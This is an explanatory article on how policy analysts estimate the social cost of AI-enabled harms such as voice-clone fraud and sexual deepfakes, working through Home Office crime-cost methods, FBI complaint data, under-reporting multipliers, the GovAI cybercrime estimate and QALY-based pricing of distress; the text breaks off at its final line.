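# Estimating the social cost of AI-enabled harms for policy analysis

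## What a social cost is and why regulators need a figure

The social cost of a harm is the total loss it causes to society, expressed in money. Governments have long estimated the social cost of crime. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, published its first estimates in Brand and Price's *The economic and social costs of crime* (2000) and has revised them several times since. Regulators considering rules on the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) can use the same methods. They have to compare the cost of a rule with the value of preventing the harm. The affected companies can usually estimate the cost of the rule, but the harm is spread over many people and poorly recorded.

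Suppose a fraudster uses an AI tool to copy a man's voice, then calls his mother, pretending to be him, and asks for money after a car accident. She sends £2,000. Over the following weeks she spends hours on calls to her bank, misses two days of work and sleeps badly. Bank staff open a case and try to trace the payment, and a police officer takes a statement. Her sister, who lost no money, stops answering calls from unknown numbers and misses one from a hospital.

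*Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, a Home Office study by Cornwell and Watkins (2026), puts the average cost of a fraud against an individual in England and Wales at £2,884. The average covers frauds of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to frauds that use cloned voices, but the breakdown gives an idea of the size of each consequence.

| Consequence | Who bears it | What kind of cost | Average per fraud |
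|---|---|---|---|
| Money leaves the victim's account | Victim, or the bank if it refunds her | Private loss; a transfer for society | £1,008 |
| Distress | Victim | Private loss that is also a social cost | £613 |
| Time off work and slower work afterwards | Victim and employer | Resource cost | £355 |
| Counselling | Health service | Resource cost to a third party | £279 |
| The bank's work on the case | Bank and its customers | Resource cost to a third party | £218 |
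| Police time | Taxpayers | Resource cost to a third party | £59 |
| Prosecution, courts, prison | Taxpayers | Resource cost to a third party | £77 |
| The bank's fraud prevention | Bank and its customers | Resource cost, paid before the call | £274 |
| Later caution among people who lost nothing | Family, friends, the public | Effect on third parties | No figure |

The £2,000 is a real loss to the victim, but the money still exists, and the fraudster has it. This is a *transfer*. The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *Cost-benefit analysis* (2026) defines a transfer as involving no direct change in the use of resources, with the recipient's benefit offsetting the payer's cost. If the bank refunds the woman, another transfer shifts the loss from her to the bank, so Cornwell and Watkins leave refunds out of their total. They include the stolen money, though economists disagree about whether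 an offender's gain should count as a benefit to society.

A *resource cost* uses up labour, time or equipment that people could have put to another purpose. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, value police time by what officers would otherwise have done with it. Distress uses up no labour or equipment, but it belongs in the total because nobody gains what the victim loses. The standard in HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for judging policies, includes all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, whether or not money changes hands.

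The £2,884 consists of £1,008 in stolen money and £1,876 in other costs, so on average each pound stolen comes with about £1.86 of other costs. That ratio would not hold for every scam, since police time and distress are unlikely to rise in proportion to the amount stolen.

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, so the decision-maker has little reason to consider it. A company that sells cloned voices without checking that the speaker agreed saves money, while the victim, her bank, the police and her family bear the costs when a voice is misused. This gap between private saving and social cost is the usual economic argument for regulation. The Ministry for Regulation advises analysts to start their list of benefits from the market failure that a regulation is meant to address, and a social cost estimate shows how large that failure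 is.

### What counts as AI-enabled harm

AI-enabled harm is harm from misuse that an AI system made possible, cheaper, more frequent or more damaging. The term covers fraud and impersonation, cyberattacks, sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, and damage to people's trust in what they see and hear. It excludes unintended harm, such as harm from a biased hiring tool or a wrong diagnosis.

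*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) distinguishes between kinds of intentional harm, using more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive built largely from press reports. "Misuse" means using a system against its developer's intentions, as when hackers used ChatGPT for phishing. "Harm by design" covers tools built for a harmful purpose, such as "nudify" apps that generate fake nude pictures of real people. Cost estimates should group the two because the victim's loss is the same either way, but the distinction matters later, when a regulator decides whether to bind the developer or the user. Hoffmann also requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. Cost estimates need the same condition, so that a fraud isn't counted as AI-enabled merely because the fraudster had a chatbot open.

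The official figures do not follow these boundaries. Cornwell and Watkins exclude hacking and ransomware, which British law treats as computer misuse. Haslam and colleagues estimate that computer misuse against individuals cost £750 an incident in 2019–20, but they include nothing for police work because the police data they used had no category for computer misuse. Their list of offences has no separate entry for sexual deepfakes and does not cover damage to trust, which is not an offence.

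### Why the harm is hard to see

AI-enabled harm is spread thinly over many people, few of whom report it. Cornwell and Watkins cite an official estimate that only 14% of frauds are reported to the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting service. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, warns that recorded fraud is a poor guide to the volume of fraud because so much goes unreported. Haslam and colleagues estimate that there are about 33 computer misuse incidents for every one on record.

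AI makes harms harder to measure. Cornwell and Watkins note that some people may never realise that a fraudster has deceived them. Others know that they lost money but cannot tell whether the voice on the line was synthetic or a language model wrote the email. Even a victim who reports everything she knows may therefore leave out whether AI was involved, which is what a regulator of AI most needs to know. Incident archives fill only part of the gap. Hoffmann points out that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that attract journalists and misses harms that do not happen as separate events. A slow loss of confidence in phone calls or video is one such harm.

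The people who would gain from a rule are at a disadvantage when regulators consider it. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), its manual for officials who draft laws, observes that the costs of an initiative often fall on a specific group, while the benefits tend to be spread across society and take longer to appear. A few firms can tell a regulator what a consent check will cost them. A hundred thousand people who each lost a few hundred pounds are unlikely to attend the hearing, and an estimate of social cost is one way to bring their losses to the regulator's attention.

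Brand and Price also wanted such figures in order to direct public money towards the crimes that do the most harm instead of the most numerous ones. Haslam and colleagues count 673 homicides in 2019–20, less than 0.01% of crimes against individuals but almost 4% of their cost. They put physical and emotional harm at 47% of the cost of crime against individuals, and property stolen or damaged at 12%. This split matters for sexual deepfakes, because a victim may lose no money, and a tally of cash losses would then put the cost at zero.

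Haslam and colleagues concede that pricing distress may seem reductive to people who have lived through these crimes, but they argue that a common scale makes distress comparable with cash losses and police budgets. Leaving it unpriced seems worse in a document that adds up monetary costs, because readers can easily take a blank for a zero.

### The basic formula

Most estimates, however elaborate, rest on one sum:

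$$C = \sum_i N_i \times r_i \times u_i$$

*C* is the total social cost over a year, and *i* indexes the types of harm. For each type, *N* is the number of people or firms exposed, *r* is the victimisation rate (incidents per person or firm in the year) and *u* is the *unit cost*, the average social cost of one incident.

England and Wales have roughly 50 million residents aged 16 or over. Cornwell and Watkins' figures imply about 3.18 million incidents of fraud against individuals, or some 6.4 for every 100 of these residents. At £2,884 per incident, this gives their total of £9.2 billion. The costs of other harms are added to this, each calculated for its own population, such as firms for attacks on business networks. All the costs need to be in the same year's prices.

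Each factor can be wrong independently. An analyst who takes *r* from police records but *u* from a survey of all victims will miss most of the harm. Haslam and colleagues publish multipliers for this case, which convert recorded crimes into estimated crimes. For cloned-voice scams, *r* is again the weak factor, because Cornwell and Watkins lacked the data to split their total by type of fraud.

### Total, average and marginal cost

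The *total cost* of fraud against individuals is £9.2 billion. The *average cost*, or unit cost, is that total divided by the number of incidents, which gives £2,884. The *marginal cost* is how much the total would change with one more or one fewer incident, and it can differ from the average.

Banks spent £871 million in the year on preventing fraud against individuals, or £274 an incident. Stopping one scam would save none of that, because banks would keep the same software and staff. Haslam and colleagues tell analysts to decide case by case whether to count such spending, because people are unlikely to cut back on burglar alarms after a small fall in crime but may after a large one. Without the £274, the saving from one prevented fraud is about £2,610.

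Suppose a rule requires voice-cloning services to check the speaker's consent, costs them £27 million a year, and prevents 10,000 scams a year of average severity. At the full average cost per scam, the benefit is £28.8 million and the rule seems to pay for itself. At the marginal cost, the benefit is £26.1 million, which is less than the rule costs. The comparison does not use the £9.2 billion figure, although that is the number most likely to appear in a press release.

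A rule should be judged by the marginal harm it prevents, because that is the only part of the total that it changes. That harm depends on which scams the rule would stop. If the consent check deters only casual offenders, the scams it prevents may be less harmful than average. Some fraudsters will switch to text messages or to a foreign service that makes no checks, and the harm from those scams has to be subtracted from the benefit.

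### What an impact assessment does

An *impact assessment* is an official document that sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives so that decision-makers can compare them. The European Commission requires its own assessments to describe the impacts of each option, identify who is affected, and compare the options.

The comparison starts from a baseline, the situation expected without the rule, which may differ from the present one. The Ministry for Regulation gives the example of businesses that are already developing their own solution to a problem. If phone companies were about to block most spoofed calls anyway, analysts could credit a new law only with stopping scams that would still have got through.

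Costs and benefits also arrive at different times. A company pays for a consent check mostly at the start, whereas the avoided scams accumulate over years. Analysts therefore *discount* later amounts, dividing each by a factor that grows with the delay, and add up the results to obtain the *net present value* (NPV):

$$NPV = \sum_t \frac{B_t - C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

In this formula *B* and *C* are the benefits and costs in year *t*, and *r*, which earlier stood for the rate of victimisation, is now the discount rate. In autumn 2026 the British government cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026), as Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) had recommended. Avoiding £100 of harm ten years from now was worth £71 today at the old rate and is worth £74 at the new one. The change is modest over ten years and slightly favours rules whose benefits come late.

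A positive NPV means that the priced benefits exceed the priced costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) stresses that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money, and that a proposal whose priced benefits fall below its costs may still be worthwhile if large benefits remain unpriced. Where officials can price only the costs, they can still use break-even analysis, which calculates how much harm the rule would have to prevent to cover its costs.

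Researchers use three kinds of method to estimate the harm itself. Loss-based methods add up victims' losses, including a money value for distress, and what banks, hospitals and police spend afterwards. Defence-based methods count what people and firms spend to avoid becoming victims. Willingness-to-pay methods use surveys or people's choices to estimate the most they would pay for a given reduction in risk, so they can include people who lost no money, such as a victim's sister who now ignores unknown callers.

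## Counting the money victims lose

The most direct loss-based method adds up the money that offenders take from victims. Analysts get the amounts from complaint records, which contain cases that victims report to an authority, and from victim surveys, in which a sample of people or firms describe what happened to them over a period such as the past year. Complaint records contain many cases but miss most victims. Surveys reach victims who never complained, but even a large survey finds few victims, so its averages can depend on a handful of answers.

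### Complaint records

The best-known records come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from the public. Victims filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fake investments accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for another $3 billion.

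The losses reported to the FBI are mostly direct losses, meaning money that left the victim's account, and include few response costs. Victims filed 3,611 complaints about ransomware, software that locks a computer system until someone pays, and reported losses of only $32 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI explains that this figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and outside help, and that some firms report no loss at all. A factory that refused to pay but stood idle for a week could therefore be recorded as losing nothing.

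Harms that involve little money also add almost nothing to the total of victims' losses. Complainants under 20 filed 11,316 complaints of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, and their losses averaged about $115.

Complaint totals are also a poor guide to trends, because they rise both when crime rises and when more people hear about the complaints centre. Reports of fraudsters impersonating government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and the records alone cannot show how much of that increase was new crime. Analysts cannot fill the gaps by adding different agencies' records together, because that would count some losses twice. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites $7.9 billion in investment scam losses for 2025 from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That is close to the FBI's figure, and some victims will have complained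 to both.

### How a complaint comes to be labelled AI-related

The 2025 edition was the first to count complaints involving AI, as the Californian television station KTVU reported in *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). There were 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The average loss was about $40,000, nearly double the average for all complaints.

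Each complaint gets a single crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud. It can also get one or more "descriptors", which record the tool or medium involved and which the FBI uses only for tracking. The AI descriptor applies when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if no one has established what the AI did or whether the offender used any.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
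|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

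Counts based on the AI label can be too high or too low. Someone who put money into a bogus "AI trading" fund would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the fraudster used none. A victim who only suspects that a voice was synthetic may mention it too. Even when a fraudster did use a chatbot, the loss isn't AI-enabled harm if the fraud would have succeeded just as well without it. But a victim who never noticed that a voice was cloned has no reason to mention AI.

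The FBI suggests that its $893 million figure for AI-related losses is an undercount. It contrasts the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI. The $893 million is best read as the losses of people who complained and mentioned AI, and is neither a minimum nor a maximum for AI-enabled fraud.

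The breakdown also has gaps. The crime types listed for AI-related complaints, including those left out of the table above, add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million with no type. The FBI reports losses of just over $5 million from calls like the one in the first section, in which a relative seems to be in distress. The AI-related complaints also include 214 about crimes against children, with recorded losses totaling $9,866.

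### Victim surveys

Surveying people directly can capture losses that victims are reluctant to complain about, and it provides both the victimisation rate and the average loss for the basic formula. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime and preferred two surveys to everything else.

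For its 2025 survey of cyber security breaches, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) questioned a random sample of 2,180 businesses with employees. Some 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, and 16% of those had suffered a concrete consequence, such as stolen money or corrupted software. For the businesses that suffered such a consequence, the worst incident cost £8,260 on average.

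In the summer of 2020, Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked about 10,000 American adults about six crimes: goods that never arrived, buyers who never paid, extortion, overpayment scams, advance-fee fraud and bank or card fraud. They described each crime without jargon.

Both surveys have so few respondents with losses to report that a single extreme answer can shift the result a long way. In the American survey, 1.082% of respondents had lost money to bank or card fraud, which is roughly 108 people, and 0.052% had fallen for an overpayment scam, which is about five. In the British survey, the percentages imply that only about 150 firms had a cost to report. Lukosiute and colleagues add that DSIT collected cost data from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees. Some British firms employ more than 100,000 people, so the average could depend heavily on whether the sample included one of them.

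Surveys have other weaknesses. Nobody checks the answers against bank statements, and respondents may differ on what counts as a cost. People who don't know they were defrauded can't report it to an interviewer or to the police. The estimate also covers only the crimes the survey asks about. Breen and colleagues did not ask about investment fraud, which is now the largest category in the FBI's records and accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses recorded there.

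### Scaling up for losses nobody reports

Analysts who have only complaint records usually apply an *under-reporting multiplier*, which scales up reported losses to account for victims who never report. If one victim in ten complains, the multiplier is ten. Lukosiute and colleagues show how strongly the estimated loss depends on this multiplier. They divide the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 by an assumed reporting rate, then multiply by 3.8 because the world economy is about 3.8 times the size of the American one. The table shows the results for several reporting rates.

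| Share of losses that victims report | Multiplier | World losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $631 billion |
| 14% | 7.1 | $451 billion |
| 18% | 5.6 | $350 billion |
| 50% | 2 | $126 billion |
| 90% | 1.1 | $70 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues give a plausible range of $70 billion to $630 billion. The ninefold spread comes entirely from the assumed reporting rate, which runs from 10% to 90%. The 90% case is deliberately extreme. The 10% figure comes from a former head of IC3, who said that complaints represented only 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016, though Lukosiute and colleagues call the basis for that claim unclear. Other estimates are similar, at 14% for British fraud (see the first section) and 10% to 18% for businesses.

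All those rates count victims, however, while the multiplier is applied to money. The two match only if people who stay silent lose as much on average as people who complain. Let *R* be reported losses, *q* the share of victims who report, and *k* the average unreported loss divided by the average reported one. Then the true total is

$$T = R \times \left(1 + k \times \frac{1-q}{q}\right)$$

With *q* at 10% and *k* at 1, the multiplier is 10. If unreported losses are half the size of reported ones, it falls to 5.5, and if they are a tenth of the size, it falls to 1.9. Few people would file a federal complaint over a £20 parcel, so *k* is probably well below 1 for many crimes.

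The American survey allows a rough check because the crimes it covers correspond to categories in the FBI's records. The next table compares the survey results, scaled to 267 million adults and raised by 25% for inflation, with the 2025 complaints.

| Crime | Average loss, FBI complaints | Average loss, survey | Victims per complaint | Dollars lost per dollar reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-payment and non-delivery | $8,913 | $182 | 168 | 3.4 |
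| Overpayment | $10,437 | $470 | 63 | 2.9 |
| Advance fee | $20,086 | $2,074 | 96 | 10 |
| Bank and card fraud | $15,056 | $4,432 | 154 | 45 |
| Extortion | $1,374 | $949 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The comparison is crude because the survey is five years older than the complaints, the categories do not match exactly, and the overpayment row depends on about five people. In the first row, about 168 people lost money on a purchase or sale for every one who complained to the FBI, but total losses were only about three and a half times reported losses because complainants lost much more on average. Multiplying reported losses by 168 would therefore overstate total losses by a factor of about fifty.

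Unreported losses are smaller on average in every row, but a multiplier of ten is not necessarily too high. Card fraud victims mostly deal with their bank, so the FBI hears about only a tiny part of their losses. The table does show that no single multiplier suits all crimes, and an average one will be badly wrong for some.

The survey provides no check for investment fraud, the crime that matters most for the AI figure. Its victims may have a different reason for not reporting, which is that they don't know they are victims. An FBI operation looks for victims of fake cryptocurrency investments and warns them, and 78% of the 3,780 people it notified in 2025 did not know they were being defrauded. These people can't complain however much they have lost, so unreported investment losses may be as large as reported ones.

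The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has nevertheless applied one multiplier to all losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises its estimate. The federation scales the FBI's total of $20.877 billion up to $148.2 billion, a multiplier of about 7.1, which is what a reporting rate of 14% would give. Its figure for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's $893 million. The $6.3 billion must be part of the $148.2 billion, because the FBI's total already includes the AI-related complaints, although the summary describes it as an additional amount.

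This kind of multiplier also corrects the AI figure only for victims who never complained, assuming that victims of AI fraud are as likely to complain as other victims. It does not correct for victims who complained without mentioning AI, or for those who wrongly said AI was involved.

### Money that victims get back

Some reported losses are later recovered. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon reported that business email compromise had cost it more than $6 million, but its bank recalled the payment. Victims usually report soon after the event, so a database that keeps the first figure will overstate their final losses.

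The FBI can ask banks to freeze stolen money before the thief moves it. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Even if victims got all of the frozen money back and none of it had already been subtracted from reported losses, the $20.877 billion total would fall by only 3.3%. The percentage reduction in AI-related losses would probably be smaller, because about 74% of them came from complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency, and banks cannot recall cryptocurrency payments.

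The social cost also depends on how victims get their money back. When a bank freezes the thief's account and returns the contents, the theft is undone, so that amount should come off the total. A refund from the bank's own funds only moves the loss to the bank, so that amount should stay in the total. Subtracting both would make the total too low. Surveys that record what people lost "after recoveries", as an Australian one did, don't separate the two.

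### The GovAI estimate for businesses

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the annual global cost of cybercrime as a baseline for judging what AI might add. They count direct losses, response costs and defence spending, but leave out lost sales, stolen trade secrets, damage to reputation, distress and lost trust. AI companies and regulators would find it hard to work without such a figure. The report's main virtue is that it sets out nearly every step, so readers can see where the numbers come from and redo them.

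The business part starts from the DSIT survey.

| Step | Factor | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the worst incident, over all firms | 43% × 16% × £8,260 | £568 per firm | Survey |
| Conversion to dollars | about 1.28 | $726 | Exchange rate |
| From the worst incident to all incidents in the year | 3 | $2,178 | Judgement |
| All British firms with employees | 1.4 million | $3.0 billion | Official count |
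| Adding the public sector | 1.8 | $5.5 billion | Judgement |
| From Britain to the world | 32 | $176 billion | Judgement |

The report's printed formula uses slightly rounder inputs and gives $164 billion. Either figure rounds to the $200 billion in the report's table at one significant digit. About $125 billion of that is the cost of dealing with attacks, and the rest is direct loss.

The factor of 3 in the third row matters most. DSIT asked firms what their worst incident cost, so the estimate uses this factor to cover all their incidents. Lukosiute and colleagues work out from the survey's frequency bands that an affected firm suffers about 20 attacks a year. The world total would be about $59 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, which means a factor of 1, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 were as bad. They choose 3 because a few severe incidents probably account for most of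 the damage. That is a sensible argument for a factor near the bottom of the range, but it would support 2 or 5 equally well, and they say they are highly uncertain about the number.

The factor of 1.8 adjusts for hospitals, councils and other public bodies, which the cost figures omit. British government spending is about 44% of the economy, so the calculation treats the private sector as the other 56% and scales up its costs to cover both sectors. But government spending includes pensions and benefits, which are transfers, so the public sector's share of actual activity is smaller and 1.8 is probably too high.

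Scaling by GDP assumes that a dollar of economic activity attracts the same amount of cybercrime everywhere. But Lukosiute and colleagues cite the Russian security firm Kaspersky, which finds less ransomware than the global average in Russia and neighbouring countries, probably because many of the gangs operate from there. DSIT also warns against extrapolating its cost data because the margins of error are likely to be very wide. Lukosiute and colleagues accept the warning but extrapolate anyway because they want only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

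### The GovAI estimate for individuals

For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues multiply the share of Americans who suffered each of the six crimes by the average loss. The sum is about $49 per adult per year, of which $38 comes from bank and card fraud and therefore from those 108 or so respondents. They raise it by 25% for inflation between 2020 and 2024. Then they divide by *c*, the share of all cybercrime against individuals that the six crimes represent, and scale up to the adult population and the world:

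$$\frac{\$49 \times 1.25}{c} \times 267\ \text{million} \times 3.8$$

The report is inconsistent about *c*. In the version updated on 16 March 2026, the table of inputs lists *c* as 14%, but the formula in the same table uses 30%. The formula gives $444 billion with 14% and $207 billion with 30%. The table prints $240 billion, which matches neither and would need a coverage of about 26%. The final estimate uses "on the order of $200 billion", so it is evidently based on something close to the 30% version.

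Both percentages come from FBI complaint data. The six crimes made up 30% of complaints from individuals when Breen and colleagues did their work, and the report gives 14% for 2024, after investment scams and other frauds had grown. Elsewhere, though, it says the 2024 share is similar to 30%. It cites an Appendix C for the 14% but has only Appendices A and B.

Dividing by 30% estimates what all cybercrime against individuals cost around 2020, in 2024 prices. Dividing by 14% instead gives an estimate for 2024, assuming that losses to the six crimes kept pace with inflation while losses to other crimes grew faster. The 14% figure seems closer to the paper's aim of measuring current damage, and using it would raise the paper's overall total from about $500 billion to nearly $750 billion.

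Both versions also measure coverage by number of complaints, which assumes that the missing crimes are no more costly than the six in the survey. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In the FBI's 2025 data, the matching categories account for about 18% of complaints but only 5% of losses. Dividing by the share of losses instead would put the cost to individuals at close to $1.2 trillion. That is probably too high, because big losses are over-represented in complaint data, but it gives an idea of how little we can learn from the survey about crimes it left out.

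Outside figures narrow this down only a little. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report by UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, cites Global Anti-Scam Alliance research estimating that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. That is very close to the 14% version, though two uncertain estimates can agree by chance.

Lukosiute and colleagues also estimate losses from scammers' earnings, which should roughly equal what victims lose. They start with an estimated 370,000 to 500,000 people whom criminal gangs force to work in scam compounds, mostly in South-East Asia. Multiplying this number by the monthly quotas that escaped workers describe gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year, which they consider far too high because nobody knows how often workers meet the quotas. Using the ransoms that gangs demand for a worker's release gives at most $35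 billion. They guess that the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion. That would be compatible with any of the totals above, because the compounds commit only part of the world's fraud.

### The defence share and the $500 billion total

The last component is defence expenditure. Lukosiute and colleagues found three market research estimates of global cybersecurity spending in 2024 ($155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion) and took $200 billion as an approximate midpoint. They had access only to public summaries, so they could not check how the research firms reached their figures.

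Adding all $200 billion of security spending would double-count some costs, because security companies sell help after an attack as well as protection before it, and the business estimate already includes the help. For example, software that a firm replaces after a breach would appear in both figures. The paper has no breakdown of the spending, so it assumes an even split and adds $100 billion. The business estimate offers a partial check, as it puts the cost of dealing with attacks at about $125 billion. If firms had bought all of that from security companies, only $75 billion would be left for defence. In practice, some of that cost is their own staff's time, so the even split is not obviously wrong. However, market figures leave out the salaries of in-house security teams, which the paper's own definition of defence includes.

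The estimated total is roughly $500 billion a year, made up of about $200 billion for individuals, $200 billion for businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion for defence. The report gives a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This interval is a judgement of how wrong the estimate might be and is not derived from the uncertainty in each input. The outline at the start of the report gives a much narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion.

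*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on when AI developers should tighten safeguards, uses the $500 billion figure and its interval as the baseline for cyber harm, to which AI's contribution would be added. It notes that the figure is a composite. An error in one part of a composite does not show up in the total. If the coverage figure for individuals and the factor of 3 for businesses were both wrong in the same direction, the corrected total could fall outside the interval.

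The $500 billion also covers only part of the social cost as the first section defined it. For individuals, it includes only the stolen money, not the hours the mother spent on the phone to her bank or her lost sleep. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they leave out, including distress, may well exceed the losses they count.

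## Putting a money value on distress and injury

Leaving out distress can change whether a policy's benefits appear to exceed its costs. In the National Institute of Justice's *Victim Costs and Consequences* (1996), Miller, Cohen and Wiersema consider whether an extra year of prison for a rapist, which then cost $15,000 to $20,000, would be worthwhile if it prevented one rape. The victim's out-of-pocket losses, mostly for medical and mental health care, averaged $5,100, which is less than the cost of the extra year. Including pain, suffering and lost quality of life raises the average cost of a rape to $87,000, at least four times the cost of the extra year.

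Counting suffering also changes how crimes rank by cost. Out-of-pocket losses from rape in the United States came to about $7.5 billion a year, roughly the same as from burglary and less than the $9 billion from larceny, or simple theft. When Miller and colleagues added suffering, the cost of rape rose to $127 billion, far more than that of either.

Sexual deepfakes, meaning fake nude or pornographic images of real people, usually cause neither financial loss nor physical injury, so the harm consists of distress and its effects, such as lost work and counselling. Distress has no budget that analysts can divide by the number of crimes, as they do with police spending, so they have to work from the bottom up, finding out what happens to a typical victim and pricing each effect. The Home Office sets these prices using quality-adjusted life years, and the best-known American studies use jury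 awards.

### The Home Office method

A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is one year of life in full health. Someone whose condition lowers their quality of life by 10% for a year loses a tenth of a QALY. For non-violent crimes, the Home Office used to ask victims how much money would compensate them. Heeks and colleagues (2018), in the second edition of the study that Brand and Price began, dropped that question because people are unlikely to value long-term effects accurately, and they applied QALYs to every crime. Haslam and colleagues kept the method for their 2019–20 estimates:

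$$H_c = \sum_i L_{i,c} \times Q_i \times D_{i,c} \times V$$

*H* is the average cost of the physical and emotional harm from crime *c*, and *i* indexes the possible effects, from a black eye to depression. For each effect, *L* is the likelihood that a victim suffers it, *Q* is the share of quality of life lost, and *D* is the duration in years. *V* is the value of one QALY.

Most of the likelihoods come from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks victims how the crime affected them. The losses in quality of life come from disability weights, a published scale on which 0 is full health and 1 is death. Most of the durations come from a 2005 study by Dolan and colleagues. The value of a QALY is £70,000, the figure the Treasury recommends.

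For example, the weight for moderate anxiety is 13.3%, so a year of it costs 13.3% of £70,000, or £9,310. Haslam and colleagues assume that anxiety lasts three years after a violent crime and two months after a non-violent one. For crimes that can be either, which they call semi-violent, they use the average of about 19 months, which costs £14,660 after discounting the second year.

| Effect | Loss of quality of life | After a non-violent crime | After a semi-violent crime | After a violent crime |
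|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 3.0% | 15 months, £2,620 | 15 months, £2,620 | 15 months, £2,620 |
| Depression | 14.5% | 2 months, £1,700 | 7 months, £5,920 | 12 months, £10,150 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 13.3% | 2 months, £1,550 | 19 months, £14,660 | 36 months, £27,520 |

These costs apply only to victims who have the effect, and most don't. To get the average cost for a crime, the analyst multiplies each cost by the likelihood that a victim has that effect. The example below uses the Home Office category "other sexual offences", which covers sexual offences other than rape and counts as semi-violent.

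| Effect | Share of victims | Cost if suffered | Average per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 23% | £2,620 | £603 |
| Depression | 8% | £5,920 | £474 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 18% | £14,660 | £2,639 |
| Physical injuries | Up to 4% for each | £0 to £830 | £26 |
| Total | | | About £3,740 |

Haslam and colleagues give a figure of £4,210 for sexual offences, but their published inputs produce about £3,740, which is 11% lower. Rounding the likelihoods to whole percentages could explain only about £120 of the £470 gap. The same calculation comes within £30 of the published figures for violence without injury (£3,850) and cybercrime (£270), so the sexual offences figure appears to include something that the published tables do not.

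### How far the QALY figure depends on its assumptions

Anxiety accounts for about 70% of the £3,740, so the result depends heavily on how long anxiety is assumed to last, which depends on the category the analyst chose. With the same likelihoods, the three emotional effects would cost £1,020 per victim using the durations for a non-violent crime and £6,370 using those for a violent crime. Only the assumed durations of depression and anxiety differ between these two figures.

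The harm also varies widely around the average. A victim with all three emotional effects has a loss of £23,200, while at least half of victims report none of them. Rare but lasting effects can add a great deal. The model assumes that 1.8% of rape victims go on to abuse drugs, 2.3% abuse alcohol and 5% develop obesity or an eating disorder, each for five years. These effects add about £9,600 to the average cost of harm from a rape, which is £26,340. A survey with few victims could easily miss effects this rare.

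Several choices lower the figures. Haslam and colleagues use the weight for a mild depressive episode even when a victim's depression is severe. They leave out other reactions recorded in the Crime Survey, such as shock, because they have no weight or duration for them, though they expect this to matter little. They also have no estimate for the fear that a crime causes in the victim's family.

The £70,000 value has the opposite effect. Cornwell and Watkins give it in 2022 prices, but Haslam and colleagues use it unchanged in estimates at 2019–20 prices. Adjusting for inflation would lower every harm figure by roughly a tenth. They may have left it unchanged because official guidance holds the value constant when the price year changes, but this makes the harm figures harder to compare with cash losses from the same year.

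### Jury awards

American juries in civil cases routinely put a money value on pain and suffering when they award damages. In *Pain, Suffering, and Jury Awards* (1988), Cohen estimated the cost of crimes by combining awards from personal injury cases, most of which concern accidents, with data on how often crime victims are injured. He objected that earlier studies counted only out-of-pocket expenses, and that comparing house prices in safe and dangerous areas could not give the cost of an individual crime.

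Miller and colleagues refined the method. According to *Costs and Consequences*, the Medical University of South Carolina's summary of their study, they used awards to crime victims and burn victims, excluding punitive damages, which juries add to punish the defendant. They estimated how awards vary with the victim's out-of-pocket costs and characteristics and the severity of the injury, then used that relationship to estimate the award for a typical crime. For deaths, they used what people spend to reduce their risk of dying.

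The Office of Justice Programs, the part of the US Department of Justice that includes the National Institute of Justice, published these averages from the study.

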